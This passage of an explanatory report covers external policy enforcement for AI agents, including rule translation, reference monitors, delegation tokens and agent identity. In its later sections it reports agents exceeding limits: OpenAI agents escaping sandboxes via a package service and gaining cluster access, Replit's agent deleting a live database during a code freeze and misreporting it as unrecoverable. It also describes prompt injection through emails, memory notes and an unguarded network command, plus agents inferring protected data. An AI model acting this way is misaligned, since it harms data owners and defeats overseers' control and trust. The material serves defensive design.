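That share is a proportion of requirements, so it doesn't measure how many failures or how much harm the checks would prevent. Suppose fixed logic enforces 74 of an agent's 100 rules, but breaches of those 74 cause only 20 of its 100 serious accidents. Perfect enforcement would still leave 80 accidents. The medical tests show how checks could miss serious harm. Hong and colleagues switched on checks for only 23 of the 34 enforceable requirements. Ten of the others needed medical knowledge that the team did not have, such as the right dosage units for each drug, where an error can be fatal.

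### Translating instructions into policy code

Hong and colleagues wrote their checks by hand. Mondl and colleagues tried to automate the work, using the same medical policy. Their system has four steps:

1. Software reads the definitions of the agent's tools and builds a schema, a list of every action and field that a rule may mention.
2. A language model, Gemini 3 Pro, reads the schema, the agent's instructions and the policy documents, and drafts rules in Cedar.
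3. A "hard critic", which is fixed software, looks for syntax errors, names that are not in the schema, rules that contradict each other and rules that have no effect. It returns any errors to the drafting model, up to three times.
4. A "soft critic", made of two passes by the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash, compares the meaning of the rules with the original text and sends back its objections.

Mondl and colleagues replayed recorded runs of the medical agent through the finished rules and extra rules that another model had copied from Hong and colleagues' software. On ordinary tasks with purpose-built tools, the rules blocked something in 173 of 300 runs. Most of the other runs only read data. The rules blocked 79 of the 84 runs in which the agent tried to write to a patient's record.

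Mondl and colleagues attribute the high rate to wider coverage of the policy. But a rule set that stops nearly every entry in a patient's record could also be useless to a hospital. The replay does not show which is the case, because the recorded agent could not respond to a refusal, for example by asking for the missing confirmation. The researchers also did not measure task success. They warn that developers tend to switch off protections that get in the way.

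Two of the published rules also conflict for routine orders. One forbids marking an order "stat" (immediate) unless the user asked for urgency. The other, copied from the earlier software, forbids any priority other than "stat". A routine order can therefore pass only if the agent leaves the priority blank. A search for outright contradictions may miss this conflict because a "stat" order satisfies both rules when the user asked for urgency.

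Dantas and colleagues consider translation the field's bottleneck. They cite a benchmark on which GPT-4o translated descriptions of planning problems into PDDL, a formal language. Its output was syntactically valid 96.1 per cent of the time but had the right meaning only 24.8 per cent of the time. The best specially trained model reached 34.2 per cent. If a rule has the wrong meaning, a proof that the agent obeys it gives false assurance. The survey rates the certainty of this evidence as very low because it comes from a single benchmark.

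Newer results are much better. *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL* (2026) found that leading models routinely translated goals for video game testing correctly, though ambiguous language caused some failures. Habib and colleagues had open-weight models translate 714 sentences from real requirement documents, and 95.7 per cent of the translations were faithful. These tasks differ too much for the percentages to form a trend. A sentence about who may read a file, for example, is easier to translate than a whole planning problem.

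Developers' own rules are not a perfect standard either. In *Reparo*, Mostofa, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 228 software projects across three policy languages. Depending on the language, between 40.6 and 55.7 per cent of the projects' existing policies failed the official validity check. Writing policies is hard partly because the rules are rarely all in one place. In an online bookshop, the documentation allowed publishers to view their own books, while a comment in the code gave one publisher access to a book owned by someone else. A policy translated from the documentation alone would have missed that exception.

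### Checking the meaning of a rule

Fixed logic always gives the same answer to the same input, even if that answer is wrong. *ToolGuardian* (2026) makes this point about its own rules and recommends using scenarios written by people other than the rule's author. It also recommends mutation tests, in which someone plants errors to see whether the checks find them.

In such a test, the five structural checks of an earlier system by members of Habib's team caught only 9.2 per cent of planted errors in meaning. For example, if a sentence let a user see a patient's identification number but the corresponding rule gave access to the whole record, the rule would still pass every check because it was well formed.

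Habib and colleagues now turn each rule back into an English sentence and have a model judge whether the source sentence supports it. This sent about 75 of 714 sentences (10.5 per cent) to a person for review and caught 26 of the 31 errors. That is a good result for so little reading, but five wrong rules got past the check. A team should not rely on a model's explanation alone, since *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis* (2025) found that models can explain a policy consistently and still fail to reconstruct an equivalent one.

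Conditions can also be lost in the last step, when the rules are exported. Habib and colleagues use an export format that cannot express conditions such as "after registration closes", so it keeps them only as comments, which the enforcing software ignores. A conditional permission would then apply all the time. Habib and colleagues also tested a stricter export that leaves out such permissions.

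Vatsa, Shome and colleagues (2026), in *AutoCedar*, settle the meaning before a model writes the policy. A reviewer, who may be a person or another model, approves small conditions one at a time, each next to its source sentence. Software combines them into "floors", the requests that the policy must allow, and "ceilings", the limits on what it may allow. A solver then checks every possible request, not just a sample:

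floor ⊆ policy ⊆ ceiling

For the laptop rule, the floor would contain requests to disconnect recently checked office laptops, and the ceiling would exclude pumps. If a draft fails, the solver returns a specific request that the draft handles wrongly.

On 200 cases with a known correct answer, this method produced an equivalent policy in 89 per cent, against 66 per cent when the same model, GPT-6-Luna, wrote the policy directly. In another 19 cases it delivered a policy that did not match the correct one. A solver can compare a policy only with the conditions that the reviewer approved. In one example, a band's members may download its album. If the schema records only that someone is a "band member", members of any band can download the album, and no later check will find the mistake.

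### What to do with rules that stay vague

Making some requirements exact defeats their purpose. Hong and colleagues found four kinds that fixed logic could not enforce: rules about tone, bans on invented information, instructions to follow a procedure in order, and rules that need common sense. A team can handle these in several ways and should choose based on the harm that would result if the rule failed.

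Mistakes in tone are usually the least dangerous. A fixed template can handle messages that need exact wording, such as a cancellation notice, and a second model can screen the rest. Tone affects safety when it changes what people do, for example when a medical assistant makes a guess sound like a diagnosis.

Rules can check only part of clinical appropriateness. Pharmacists can write rules for maximum doses, units and known allergies. Software can also require an allergy review before a prescription, but in the rules from Mondl and colleagues, the evidence for that review is a pattern of words in what the user typed. This does not establish that anyone read the allergy list or that the drug suits the patient, which a clinician needs to judge.

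*PolicyGuard* (2026) combines a model with fixed logic to check documents against company policy. The model answers small factual questions and quotes the passage that supports each answer, and the logic then decides whether the document complies. A security team could judge whether a response is proportionate in a similar way, by asking whether the alarm names a known attack and whether anyone is using the device. The logic is exact, but the model's answers can be wrong, so this method suits reversible actions better than those whose effects may be permanent, such as stopping a pump.

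### When the rules of two domains collide

An infusion pump is both a networked computer and a medical device. The security team may require the agent to isolate any compromised device within five minutes, while the clinical team may forbid it to disconnect a pump in use. Both rules are reasonable and checkable, but the agent cannot obey both if a pump is compromised while in use.

In Cedar, a rule that forbids an action overrides one that permits it, so a rule against disconnecting the pump would keep it connected even if an intruder were changing the dose. This default is sensible for ordinary permissions, but here it would apply without anyone having decided whether the pump is safer online.

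Software can find many of these clashes in advance. The system by Habib and colleagues reports an error when one rule allows an action and another forbids it under the same condition, and a warning when the conditions differ. Vatsa and colleagues return conflicts to the reviewer instead of letting the override settle them. Both methods need all the rules in one place and in the same vocabulary. If the security team writes "endpoint" and the clinical team writes "pump", a search for rules about the same device may find nothing.

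The two teams then have to write a joint rule. For example, it might let the agent call the ward and block the pump's traffic to everything except the nurses' monitoring station, but let only a clinician order a full disconnection. This rule needs its own tests, because neither team's existing tests will cover it.

### Who signs a rule off

The person accountable for the harm a wrong rule would cause should approve that rule. This would be a senior clinician or pharmacist for drug orders, the head of security for disconnections, and a machine safety engineer for a robot's stop routine. An engineer should separately confirm that the code matches the approved meaning. For a joint rule, the approvers from both domains sign, and the organisation names in advance who decides if they disagree.

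Buying the agent from a supplier does not necessarily transfer that responsibility. In the Vietnamese sanctions case, Tuan and Sanyal note that the law makes the bank, not the vendor, liable for a missed match.

A high-impact rule may need approval from more than one person. Two annotators independently classified the sentences that Habib and colleagues used, and they did not always agree on whether a sentence granted a permission, imposed a ban or created a duty. A second reader who has not seen the first reader's answer can expose such ambiguity before the rule takes effect.

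Each rule's record should include its source sentence, the origin of every fact it uses, what it does when facts are missing, its tests, its owner and its approval date. Vatsa and colleagues' system keeps a similar record linking each sentence to the rules it produced. When a reviewer corrects the interpretation of a sentence, the system withdraws approval only for the affected conditions, then rechecks the whole new policy. The owner of the laptop rule would need such a record when the pharmacy moves its label printer.

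## Enforcing the rules outside the agent

A tested and approved rule has no effect until a policy engine applies it to the agent's requests. The engine protects people only if the agent cannot bypass it, so where it sits in the system matters as much as its logic.

### The reference monitor

Security engineers use the term reference monitor for a checkpoint between untrusted software and the resources it wants to use. The idea dates from the early 1970s and sets three requirements:

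- Every request passes through the monitor.
- The untrusted software cannot alter the monitor, its rules or the facts it uses.
- The monitor is small enough for people to verify.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), by researchers from Google, NVIDIA and several universities, recommends treating the model the way an operating system treats an unknown program, which may request anything for any reason. The monitor refuses a forbidden request without having to determine whether it came from a hidden instruction, a misunderstanding or a badly chosen goal.

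The monitor and everything it relies on form the trusted computing base. A flaw anywhere in it can defeat the protection, so engineers try to keep it small. The part that checks rules can be very small. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) uses the proof checker Lean to prove that adding a permissive rule to its engine can never undo a refusal, and that a refused request leaves the engine's records unchanged. But its trusted base also includes the operating system's kernel, the software that traces the agent's actions and a network proxy, which the proofs do not cover.

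A second language model would make a poor reference monitor. Nobody can write down exactly what it will permit, so nobody can prove that it applies the policy. An attacker can also write text that fools both it and the agent.

### One tool call, step by step

Suppose the agent core wants to disconnect an office laptop. The policy is a shortened version of the earlier Cedar rule, with a ban added:

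```
permit (agent, disconnect, device)
when { device.kind == "office laptop" &&
       device.clinicalUse == false };

forbid (agent, disconnect, device)
when { device.inVideoConsultation == true };
```

The steps below follow the procedure in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026), except for reply filtering, which comes from *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (Millstone, Akidau and colleagues, 2026).

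1. The model writes a request to disconnect device LT-0412, and the loop passes it to the monitor. Only the monitor holds credentials for the network equipment.
2. The monitor establishes which agent is asking. It takes the identity from the platform that runs the agent, because an agent that could name itself could pick a more generous policy.
3. The monitor collects the facts. The inventory lists an office laptop with no clinical use, and the consultation software shows no call in progress. The monitor also waits until its record of the agent's earlier steps is up to date.
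4. The engine applies every rule to these facts and returns a decision. Here the permission matches and the ban does not.
5. If the answer is yes, the monitor sends the command with its own credentials. If the answer is no, nothing reaches the network and the agent receives a refusal.
6. The equipment's reply returns through the monitor, which can remove anything the agent should not see.
7. The monitor logs the request, the facts, the rule that decided the matter and the outcome.

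The two designs differ on what to tell a refused agent. Palumbo and colleagues send an explanation so that the agent can, for example, get a missing approval. Millstone and colleagues send only a bare failure, because the reason for a refusal may reveal sensitive information. A hospital could reasonably do both, explaining the refusal when the user must first confirm the patient's identity but sending a bare failure when the reason is that the patient has a restricted psychiatric file.

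Step 5 can have a third outcome, in which the monitor holds the request until a person decides. The approval must apply only to the exact request that the person saw. Otherwise an agent could get approval to disconnect one laptop and then disconnect another.

Step 6 matters because whatever the agent reads can influence its next request. Millstone and colleagues added their controls one layer at a time to an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Controls that could refuse a call or withhold whole records from a reply prevented all breaches in 46.7 per cent of trials. Removing sensitive fields from the permitted records raised this to 69.4 per cent. Masking whole values and restricting what the agent could write raised it to 88.6 per cent, and masking secrets within free text raised it to 100 per cent. A monitor that can only allow or refuse a call would have missed more than half of the breaches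 in this test.

### What a check on one call misses

*OpenAgentFlow* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes three agents in one company. An accounting agent reads payroll data, a finance agent puts some of it in a budget report, and a sales agent emails the report to a customer. Each agent does its ordinary job and no single request looks wrong, but salary information has left the company.

They also measured how much the history matters by running AgentSpec, a rule checker from another research group, on 300 cases, 172 of which it should have blocked. It blocked none of the 172 when given only the pending action, but 94.2 per cent when the same rules were applied with a record of earlier actions. Most of the forbidden cases depended on earlier steps, so the gap would be smaller in everyday work.

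**Order and history.** A temporal rule depends on what has already happened. Palumbo and colleagues applied one to a coding agent, which could publish its code only after security scans had covered every recent edit, so an edit made after a scan required another scan. The limit of five laptop disconnections an hour is also a temporal rule. To enforce such rules, the monitor must keep its history through a restart. If it loses its count of disconnections, the agent can disconnect five more laptops.

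**Where data came from.** A provenance rule depends on the sources that influenced an action. Palumbo and colleagues write these rules in Datalog, a language for deriving new facts from known ones. A hospital version of their main example could be:

```
tainted(e) :- from_outside(e).
tainted(e) :- depends_on(e, d), tainted(d).

private(e) :- patient_data(e).
private(e) :- depends_on(e, d), private(d).

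deny(a) :- external_email(a), tainted(a), private(a).
```

The sign ":-" means "if", and a comma means "and". An event is tainted if it came from outside or depends, through any number of steps, on something that did. The last rule blocks an external email if both outside text and patient data have influenced it. An agent could still email a patient summary to another hospital if it had read nothing from outside, or answer an outside enquiry if it had read no patient data.

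The monitor applies such rules using a graph of every message, request and result, with links showing what could have influenced what. It cannot determine which parts of the input influenced the model's output, so it treats all of them as influences. An agent that has read one outside email may therefore stay tainted for the rest of the task.

This caution can reduce the number of ordinary tasks an agent completes. Palumbo and colleagues compared two policies on AgentDojo, a test suite of banking, messaging, travel and office tasks with hidden instructions meant to redirect the agent. Without either policy, the agent completed 83.7 per cent of ordinary tasks. The first policy blocked any consequential action once the agent had read untrusted text, and completion fell to 33.2 per cent. The second checked each action separately, for example whether the user had asked for its effect and where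 the recipient's address came from. It gave about the same protection, and the agent completed 62.5 per cent of the tasks.

When several agents work at the same time, their events have no single order, so a log sorted by time can mislead. For example, an approval at 10:02 in one conversation should not authorise a query at 10:03 in another. Palumbo and colleagues tested enforcement on a system in which five agents assess the side effects of drugs and need approval before querying US drug labels. The agents made 40 unauthorised queries in 15 runs when the requirement was only in their instructions, and none when it was enforced. All 15 answers were correct in both conditions. Enforcement raised the average time per run from 59.4 to 67.3 seconds, mainly because blocked agents had to request approval and try again.

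### When one tool can do almost anything

Rules about a "disconnect" tool are easy to write because the tool does one thing. A command shell, the text interface through which coding agents run programs, can read, change or send almost any file, and the text of a command may not show what it will do. Sistla and colleagues give an example with three commands:

1. Upload a harmless status report to an outside website.
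2. Copy a confidential inventory over the status report.
3. Upload the status report again.

The first and third commands are identical, but the monitor must allow one and refuse the other.

The system runs each command in a temporary copy of the file system and records the program's requests to the operating system. It infers simpler actions, such as "copy" and "upload", from these requests. Every file has a label, such as public or sensitive, and copying a file copies its label. In the example, the second command makes the report sensitive, so the engine blocks the third command under a rule that allows only public files to leave. A proxy holds network requests until the engine has decided. If the engine approves, the system makes the changes permanent, and otherwise it discards them.

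The traces show which files a program opened but not how it used the contents. A search through every file on the machine therefore counts as reading the secret ones, even if the agent never uses them, and the engine may refuse the agent's later actions. This caused 17 of the system's 74 false alarms in testing. Another 50 came from edits to protected files that the task had not asked for, and stopping to ask the user might be the right response to those anyway.

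### What the tests measured

The four groups tested different things, so the table does not rank their systems. "Before" means without the external checks.

| System and test | Breaches or attacks | Effect on ordinary work | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Palumbo and colleagues: AgentDojo, GPT-4o, five rounds of 949 attacks | Successful attacks fell from 14.1% to 0.9% | Completed tasks fell from 83.7% to 62.5% | Average run rose from 5.93 to 7.70 seconds |
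| Palumbo and colleagues: 164 customer service tasks, three models | Not counted without the checks | Success rose from 74.7% to 81.5% (airline) and from 86.3% to 87.4% (retail) | Typically under 1 millisecond a check |
| Millstone and colleagues: 71 tasks with business records, four models | Trials with a breach fell from 57.6% to 0.2% | Fulfilled requests fell from 79.1% to 60.9% | Not measured |
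| Sistla and colleagues: replay of recorded coding runs | Blocked 344 of 344 attacks | Blocked 4.7% of 1,590 harmless runs; task success not measured | Not measured; tracing slowed the tests |
| Chen and colleagues: 1,220 recorded actions from AgentDojo | Stopped 96.6% of unsafe actions | Stopped 2.0% of safe actions; task success not measured | Under 0.1 milliseconds on average, in a separate test that rarely needed a model |

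The checks add little time when they consist of fixed logic. In the tests by Palumbo and colleagues, most of the extra time came from agents retrying after a refusal.

The effect on task success varies much more. In customer service, an agent that breaks the airline's rules often gets the task wrong, so a refusal can steer it back to the right answer. Success rose by 31 percentage points in the airline tasks where the checks blocked something. On AgentDojo, the policy also refused legitimate actions.

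Millstone and colleagues deliberately chose requests that their policy would affect. For 12 of the 71 tasks, the correct response was to refuse or wait, but the scoring still counted the request as unfulfilled. A fairer measure is the share of trials in which the agent did the permitted work without a breach, which rose from 22.0 to 58.9 per cent. The reduction in breaches is 41 percentage points instead of 57 when each family of similar tasks has equal weight. Redpanda, which developed the system, ran this test itself on simulated versions of two business products.

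Sistla and colleagues' perfect score needs the most caution. They counted only runs in which their system could trace every action, and they refined the policy using runs from the same benchmarks. Even if the attacks had been entirely new, 344 successes without a failure would be compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 0.9 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. In a separate exercise with only ten tasks, another model tried to get past the monitor. It succeeded in 40 per cent of attempts against an early version and in none against the third, after the researchers had fixed the gaps it found.

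Claims of perfect compliance are also weakly supported in the wider literature. Dantas and colleagues describe Agent-C, which limits the words a model can produce so that it cannot write a forbidden request. With GPT-5, Agent-C raised compliance from 83.7 to 100 per cent and slightly increased task success. But they rate the certainty of seven of the field's nine main claims as "very low", the lowest rating, because each rests on one or two studies in narrow domains. They expect further studies to produce substantially different figures.

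If every request passes through a correct engine, the design guarantees perfect compliance with the written policy. Each deployment must still provide evidence that every request does pass through the engine, that the facts it uses are true, and that the policy covers the real dangers.

### The same engine in another domain

Palumbo and colleagues used one engine for customer service, drug safety, office tasks and software development. They changed the rules, the tools and the sources of facts but left the evaluation of rules alone. The same approach would let one engine serve the domains in this example:

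| | Office IT | Hospital ward | Warehouse robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Disconnect a laptop, open a ticket | Draft an order, call a nurse | Request a route, request the stop routine |
| Facts | Equipment inventory, calls in progress | Patient's identity, nurse's assignment, state of the pump | Load, position, people nearby |
| Sample rule | No disconnection during a video consultation | No order before the user confirms the patient | No new route into an occupied area |
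| If a fact is missing | Refuse and call the person on duty | Refuse and alert the nurse | Refuse; the robot's own safety controller stays in charge |

One team can test the engine's logic for all three domains, but each domain must test its own connectors, the software that translates between real tools and the terms in the rules. Testing the connectors can be most of the work. Millstone and colleagues cite a 2026 count of 1,856 tools on popular open-source servers, of which only 234 came with a formal description of what they return. Without such a description, the monitor cannot reliably find the field it should remove.

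Rules can be changed without changing the agents. Chen and colleagues added six new rules to a running system, and all six took effect at once. Moving the system to a new kind of tool is harder. It blocked 95.4 per cent of attacks in a controlled test but 82.5 per cent when agents operated a simulated Android phone, partly by tapping on its screen. The two sets of cases differ, so the change of tool may not explain the whole drop, but the result is still a reason to repeat the tests after such a move.

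Designers in each domain also have to decide what happens when the monitor fails. Millstone and colleagues have the system refuse everything in that case, which suits business records. On a hospital ward, this would also block the agent's call to the nurse, so alerts need a separate route that works without the monitor. A moving robot cannot wait for a policy server, so its motion limits have to run on the robot itself.

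### Fixed logic and model-based checks

Checks that use fixed logic are also called symbolic guardrails. A neural guardrail uses another machine-learning model, which can evaluate meaning but may give different results for the same input.

Sistla and colleagues compared their engine with Auto Mode, the model-based reviewer in Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. With its default settings, Auto Mode missed 29 of the 344 attacks and blocked 9.7 per cent of harmless runs. When the researchers gave it the text of their policy, it blocked only 3.5 per cent of harmless runs, fewer than their own engine did, but missed 37 attacks. It missed attacks hidden inside scripts because it received only the command that started the script. The comparison is biased in the engine's favour because the researchers chose runs that the engine could trace.

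Fixed rules about files and networks cannot stop every attack. An agent with permission to edit a program may use it to insert a deliberate flaw. The rules allow each action, so recognising the attack requires judging what the new code does. Sistla and colleagues found that 28.2 per cent of runs in one benchmark and 22.1 per cent in the other required such a judgement.

The two types can work in sequence. Chen and colleagues apply written rules and data checks first, then a small model, and send only difficult or high-risk actions to a larger model. On the AgentDojo cases, 41 per cent of actions reached the larger model, including 346 of the 352 unsafe ones. This sequence missed 12 unsafe actions and stopped 2.0 per cent of safe ones. When the larger model reviewed every action by itself, it missed five unsafe actions but stopped 11.4 per cent of safe ones. An office might prefer the sequence,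 while a hospital might accept more false alarms to catch seven more unsafe actions, if staff had time to deal with them.

A check can also come too late. Millstone and colleagues tested a model that reviewed the agent's messages to the user, but breaches still occurred in 58.6 per cent of trials because the agent had already read the protected data or changed a record.

Fixed logic should therefore enforce any rule that people can state exactly and whose failure would do serious harm, such as required approvals, spending limits and bans on particular tools. Models are needed to detect disguised secrets, harmful code and misleading wording. A model should be able to refuse an action or refer it to a person, but never to allow an action that fixed logic has refused. An attacker who fools the model then still cannot do anything the written rules forbid.

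### Where external enforcement fails

**Paths around the monitor.** *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes how OpenAI's agents broke out of their isolated environments during internal training and tests with some safeguards switched off. No outside attacker directed them. The environments blocked direct internet connections, but the agents could reach a shared service for downloading software packages, which could make outside requests for them. They also used the service to communicate between runs that OpenAI had meant to keep separate. They then compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster.

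The paper also describes a flaw in Claude Code, which asked for approval before running many commands that could send data out, but not before running a common network test command. A hidden instruction could make the agent leak passwords through that command. In both cases, the check on the forbidden route did not cover an equivalent one. A team should therefore list every service the agent can reach, including those that can act on its behalf, and block all traffic that does not pass through the monitor. Software that intercepts only known tools is not enough. Palumbo and colleagues acknowledge that theirs does not cover a program that opens its own network connection.

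**False or missing facts.** Chen and colleagues' system ignores an agent's own statements about where a value came from and relies on the values it observed passing through the tools. This protects against false claims about a value's origin, but the system can still miss a protected value that has been altered. In the controlled test, it let through all ten leaks with deliberately altered values. It also blocked all ten harmless values that resembled protected ones, such as order numbers. In a hospital, it would likewise miss a patient's number written out in words.

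An agent can infer protected data from data it is permitted to see. In four of the 1,065 trials with all controls switched on, the agent gave a protected email address it had never seen. It worked out the address from a person's name and the company's usual format. In another trial, the agent searched on a hidden email field and used the number of matches to learn what the field contained. Millstone and colleagues suggest limits on such searches but have not tested them.

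The monitor enforces the policy as written, which may not be what people meant. If the laptop policy omits the ban on disconnecting a laptop during a video consultation, the monitor will let the agent cut off a doctor in the middle of one, and the log will show full compliance.

Proofs can help people compare a policy with its purpose. The benchmark policy by Sistla and colleagues has 24 rules and many exceptions, which are hard to keep in mind together, so they stated seven broader requirements that a head of security can review more easily. One is that secret data never leaves the local network. They proved that the policy guarantees all seven for any sequence of actions. But the guarantee about secret data covers only files that someone has labelled as secret. If nobody labels the payroll file, the agent can send it to a customer without violating any of the seven requirements.

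## Enterprise and cybersecurity: identity, privileges and misuse limits

A policy engine can apply the right rules to a request only if it can identify which agent made the request and on whose behalf. In office and security work, agents act almost entirely through accounts, so an account's permissions limit the damage that a mistake or an attack can do.

*An AI Agent Is Not a Service Account* (Bradshaw, 2026) describes a hypothetical company that, to meet a deadline, lets a purchasing agent use an existing service account, which is meant for software rather than a person. The account has broad purchasing rights. Two weeks later, auditors find that the agent has placed orders beyond its authority, renewed contracts at outdated prices and changed suppliers' bank details. No named person is responsible for the agent, and investigators have only fragments of chats, prompts and tool logs.

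### One core, separate identities

A company can run the same core in every department while keeping everything else separate. Ordinary use does not change the model, so a patient's name entered on the ward will not reach the purchasing office through the model unless the developer later trains it on hospital conversations. The name can reach that office through shared accounts, credentials or stored notes, so each deployment needs its own.

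Many agents have no identity of their own. NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 blog post, describes how people commonly share their passwords with agents, or run agents on their own computers under their own accounts. The agent can then do anything its user can do, and its actions appear in the log as the user's. If a file is deleted, nobody can tell afterwards whether the agent or the user deleted it.

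The Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Control* (2026) proposes giving each agent a unique, short-lived identity bound to facts other software can verify, such as the signature of the agent's current code and model. Systems would recheck the identity at every critical operation. The scheme would be especially useful with a shared core, because administrators could revoke every identity bound to a flawed version, in all domains, and leave agents on other versions running.

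Organisations also have to keep track of agents' identities. SC Media's *AI agents make identity the front line of enterprise security* (2026) puts the number of agents in the thousands and recommends that companies give each one a human owner. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint guidance from six national cyber agencies in five countries, recommends a registry of approved agents. Administrators should regularly compare it with the agents that are running, and systems should refuse any agent or key not in the registry. Large organisations may be far from having such controls. According to PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026), the intelligence official Doug Cossa said in August that the US government had no unified system across its agencies for establishing an agent's identity.

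Credentials should be short-lived because they leak. An API key, a string of characters that a program sends with each request, is the quickest kind to set up. NIST points out that a key does not prove who is using it, gives broad access to the service, and often sits unprotected in configuration files and logs. If a leak goes unnoticed for a month, a credential valid for a year gives the thief a month of access, while one valid for ten minutes gives ten minutes at most. A short lifetime does less against an attacker who controls the agent itself, because the agent can request a new credential, so the defence in that case is to give the agent narrow rights.

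### Delegation step by step

Delegation means letting an agent use some of a person's or organisation's authority. In a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force, Sharif calls that person or organisation the principal and describes delegation as the foundation of accountability.

Suppose Maria, a buyer at a hospital, asks an agent to reorder tubing for infusion pumps. With standards and extensions that NIST names, the delegation could work as follows:

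1. Maria signs in, and the hospital's login system confirms her identity.
2. The agent proves its own identity. Under SPIFFE, a framework for identifying running programs, the agent gets a cryptographic identity instead of a password.
3. An authorisation server issues a token, a signed digital pass that names both Maria and the agent. OAuth 2.0 is the usual standard for this. An extension called Rich Authorization Requests lets the token contain exact limits instead of a broad label such as "purchasing".
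4. The agent sends the order with the token and signs the request with a private key. A thief who copies the token but not the key cannot use it.
5. The monitor at the tool boundary checks the token and the policy at every request. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn against checking rights only at start-up, because an attacker can exploit an outdated approval.
6. If the agent passes part of the job to a second agent, such as comparing prices, the second agent gets a narrower token. That token still names Maria and expires no later than the original.
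7. The token expires after ten minutes, or an administrator revokes it sooner.
8. The monitor logs the token, the request and the result in a place where the agent cannot write.

A simplified version of the token might contain:

```
asked by:   Maria, buyer
agent:      purchasing agent 17, core version 2026-11
may:        create one order
limits:     tubing, current supplier, up to £2,000
valid at:   purchasing system only
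expires:    10:15
```

The server works out what the token may allow by taking the overlap of three sets of rights:

token = Maria's rights ∩ the agent's rights ∩ what the task needs

For example, Maria might be allowed to approve up to £10,000 and change a supplier's bank details, while the agent can order up to £5,000 and cannot change bank details. The task needs one order of up to £2,000, so the token allows only that. If someone without purchasing rights makes the same request, the agent cannot place the order, because both the requester and the agent must have permission.

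An investigator can use these records to trace the order to the token, and the token to Maria's sign-in and the agent's key. The log does not prove that Maria wanted this particular order, because a hidden instruction in a supplier's email could have made the agent choose the wrong tubing within the limits. For purchases where this risk matters, ordinary code should show Maria the final order and record her confirmation.

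The rights a task needs are hard to know in advance. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in the NIST concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, ask how to apply least privilege to an agent whose actions are not fully predictable. One answer is to start with very few rights and let the agent ask for more. But NIST warns that people who get too many requests start clicking "allow" without reading them. Attackers already exploit this habit by flooding people with login prompts until they approve one. AI companies are working on "flight plans", in which a person approves a planned series of actions once. That approval does little unless the monitor then holds the agent to the plan.

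Booth and colleagues also list tamper-proof logs and "on behalf of" delegation as open questions. NIST has since published some answers. The August post says that existing standards allow narrow, short-lived tokens, but methods for passing limits along a chain of agents are still emerging. In September, NIST (2026) finalised its guidelines on protecting tokens from theft and misuse. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), the second post in the series, followed in October. The planned project should produce a practice guide with worked examples built in NIST's laboratories. The project will initially cover agents that an organisation runs itself, not outside agents from untrusted sources, so a hospital will have to look elsewhere for advice on record requests from a patient's personal agent.

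### How data and authority cross between domains

Suppose the hospital runs two copies of the core, one for purchasing and one for maintaining medical devices, under the same service account. The purchasing agent reads email from outside. An attacker who takes control of it with a hidden instruction also gets the account's access to the pumps, which purchasing never required. Even excellent purchasing rules do not help if the device systems check only that the account is trusted, not which agent is using it.

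Security engineers call this pattern a confused deputy, meaning that someone with few rights gets a more privileged program to act for them. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a hypothetical purchasing agent with broad access to finance systems, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool that the agent uses, then changes contracts and approves payments through it. No alarm goes off because the log shows a trusted agent doing its usual work. Other agents rely on the purchasing agent's output, so the damage can spread even if the agents share no passwords. Each weakness in the scenario is common in ordinary software. The overlap rule helps because a request that starts with the minor tool should get only that tool's rights.

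A leak through shared memory is harder to spot because it requires no login. Suppose both agents keep their notes in one store. The device agent writes that a named patient on ward 4 depends on a particular pump. A week later, the purchasing agent searches the store for reasons to speed up an order, finds the note and quotes it in an email to the supplier. This discloses the patient's details outside the hospital, even though each agent used its memory as intended.

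Notes can carry authority in the same way. "The pharmacist has approved urgent replacements" may have been true of one pump on one day, but another agent that finds the note later may treat it as permission for its own request. An attacker could also plant such a note by emailing an agent that saves summaries of its messages. Once the summary is in memory, it no longer looks as if it came from outside.

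Each domain should therefore have a separate memory store with its own key. When an agent in one domain needs a fact from another, it should request the fact through the monitor, which can check whether the person behind the request may see it. Every note should keep a label showing its origin, so that rules about outside text still apply after the agent saves that text. Systems should accept only a valid token or an entry in the approval system as proof of approval, not a note.

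Separate stores do not stop an agent with access to several sources from combining them into something more sensitive than any one of them, a problem Booth and colleagues raise. A staff rota and a list of door codes may each be fairly harmless, but together they reveal when a drug store is unattended and how to get in. The user's right to read both sources does not settle whether the user should get the combined answer.

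When the agents are kept separate, the purchasing agent cannot learn from the device agent's experience unless someone builds a way to share it, and administrators have more accounts to manage. The extra work is worth it between a ward and a purchasing office, but a shared store may be reasonable for two office agents that handle the same public documents.

### Destructive actions in production

An agent can do serious damage without an attacker. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-business community SaaStr, reported that Replit's coding agent had deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives. Lemkin had told the agent to change nothing during a code freeze. The agent's replies described the data as unrecoverable, but Lemkin restored it.

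The agent had access to the live database during development work, and the freeze existed only as an instruction in the conversation. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced that the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones, make it easier to restore data, and add a mode that lets the agent plan but not change anything. The separation is the most important of these measures. If an agent has credentials only for a test copy, a mistaken deletion wastes some working time but leaves the live data intact, even if the agent misunderstands the freeze.

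NIST warns that agents may try several routes to a goal and that, with broad access, they may delete whole datasets or codebases. Even an agent with strict limits may find a forgotten credential and use it to gain more rights. A narrow identity is of little use if the agent can read a file containing an old administrator password, so organizations should search for such passwords before deploying the agent.

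The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend that the system's designers or operators, not the agent, decide which actions need a person's approval. Two simple measures can also keep one mistaken command from removing both the data and the means of restoring it. A delete tool can hide records for 30 days before it erases them, and backups can belong to an identity that no agent can use.

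### Security agents need dangerous privileges

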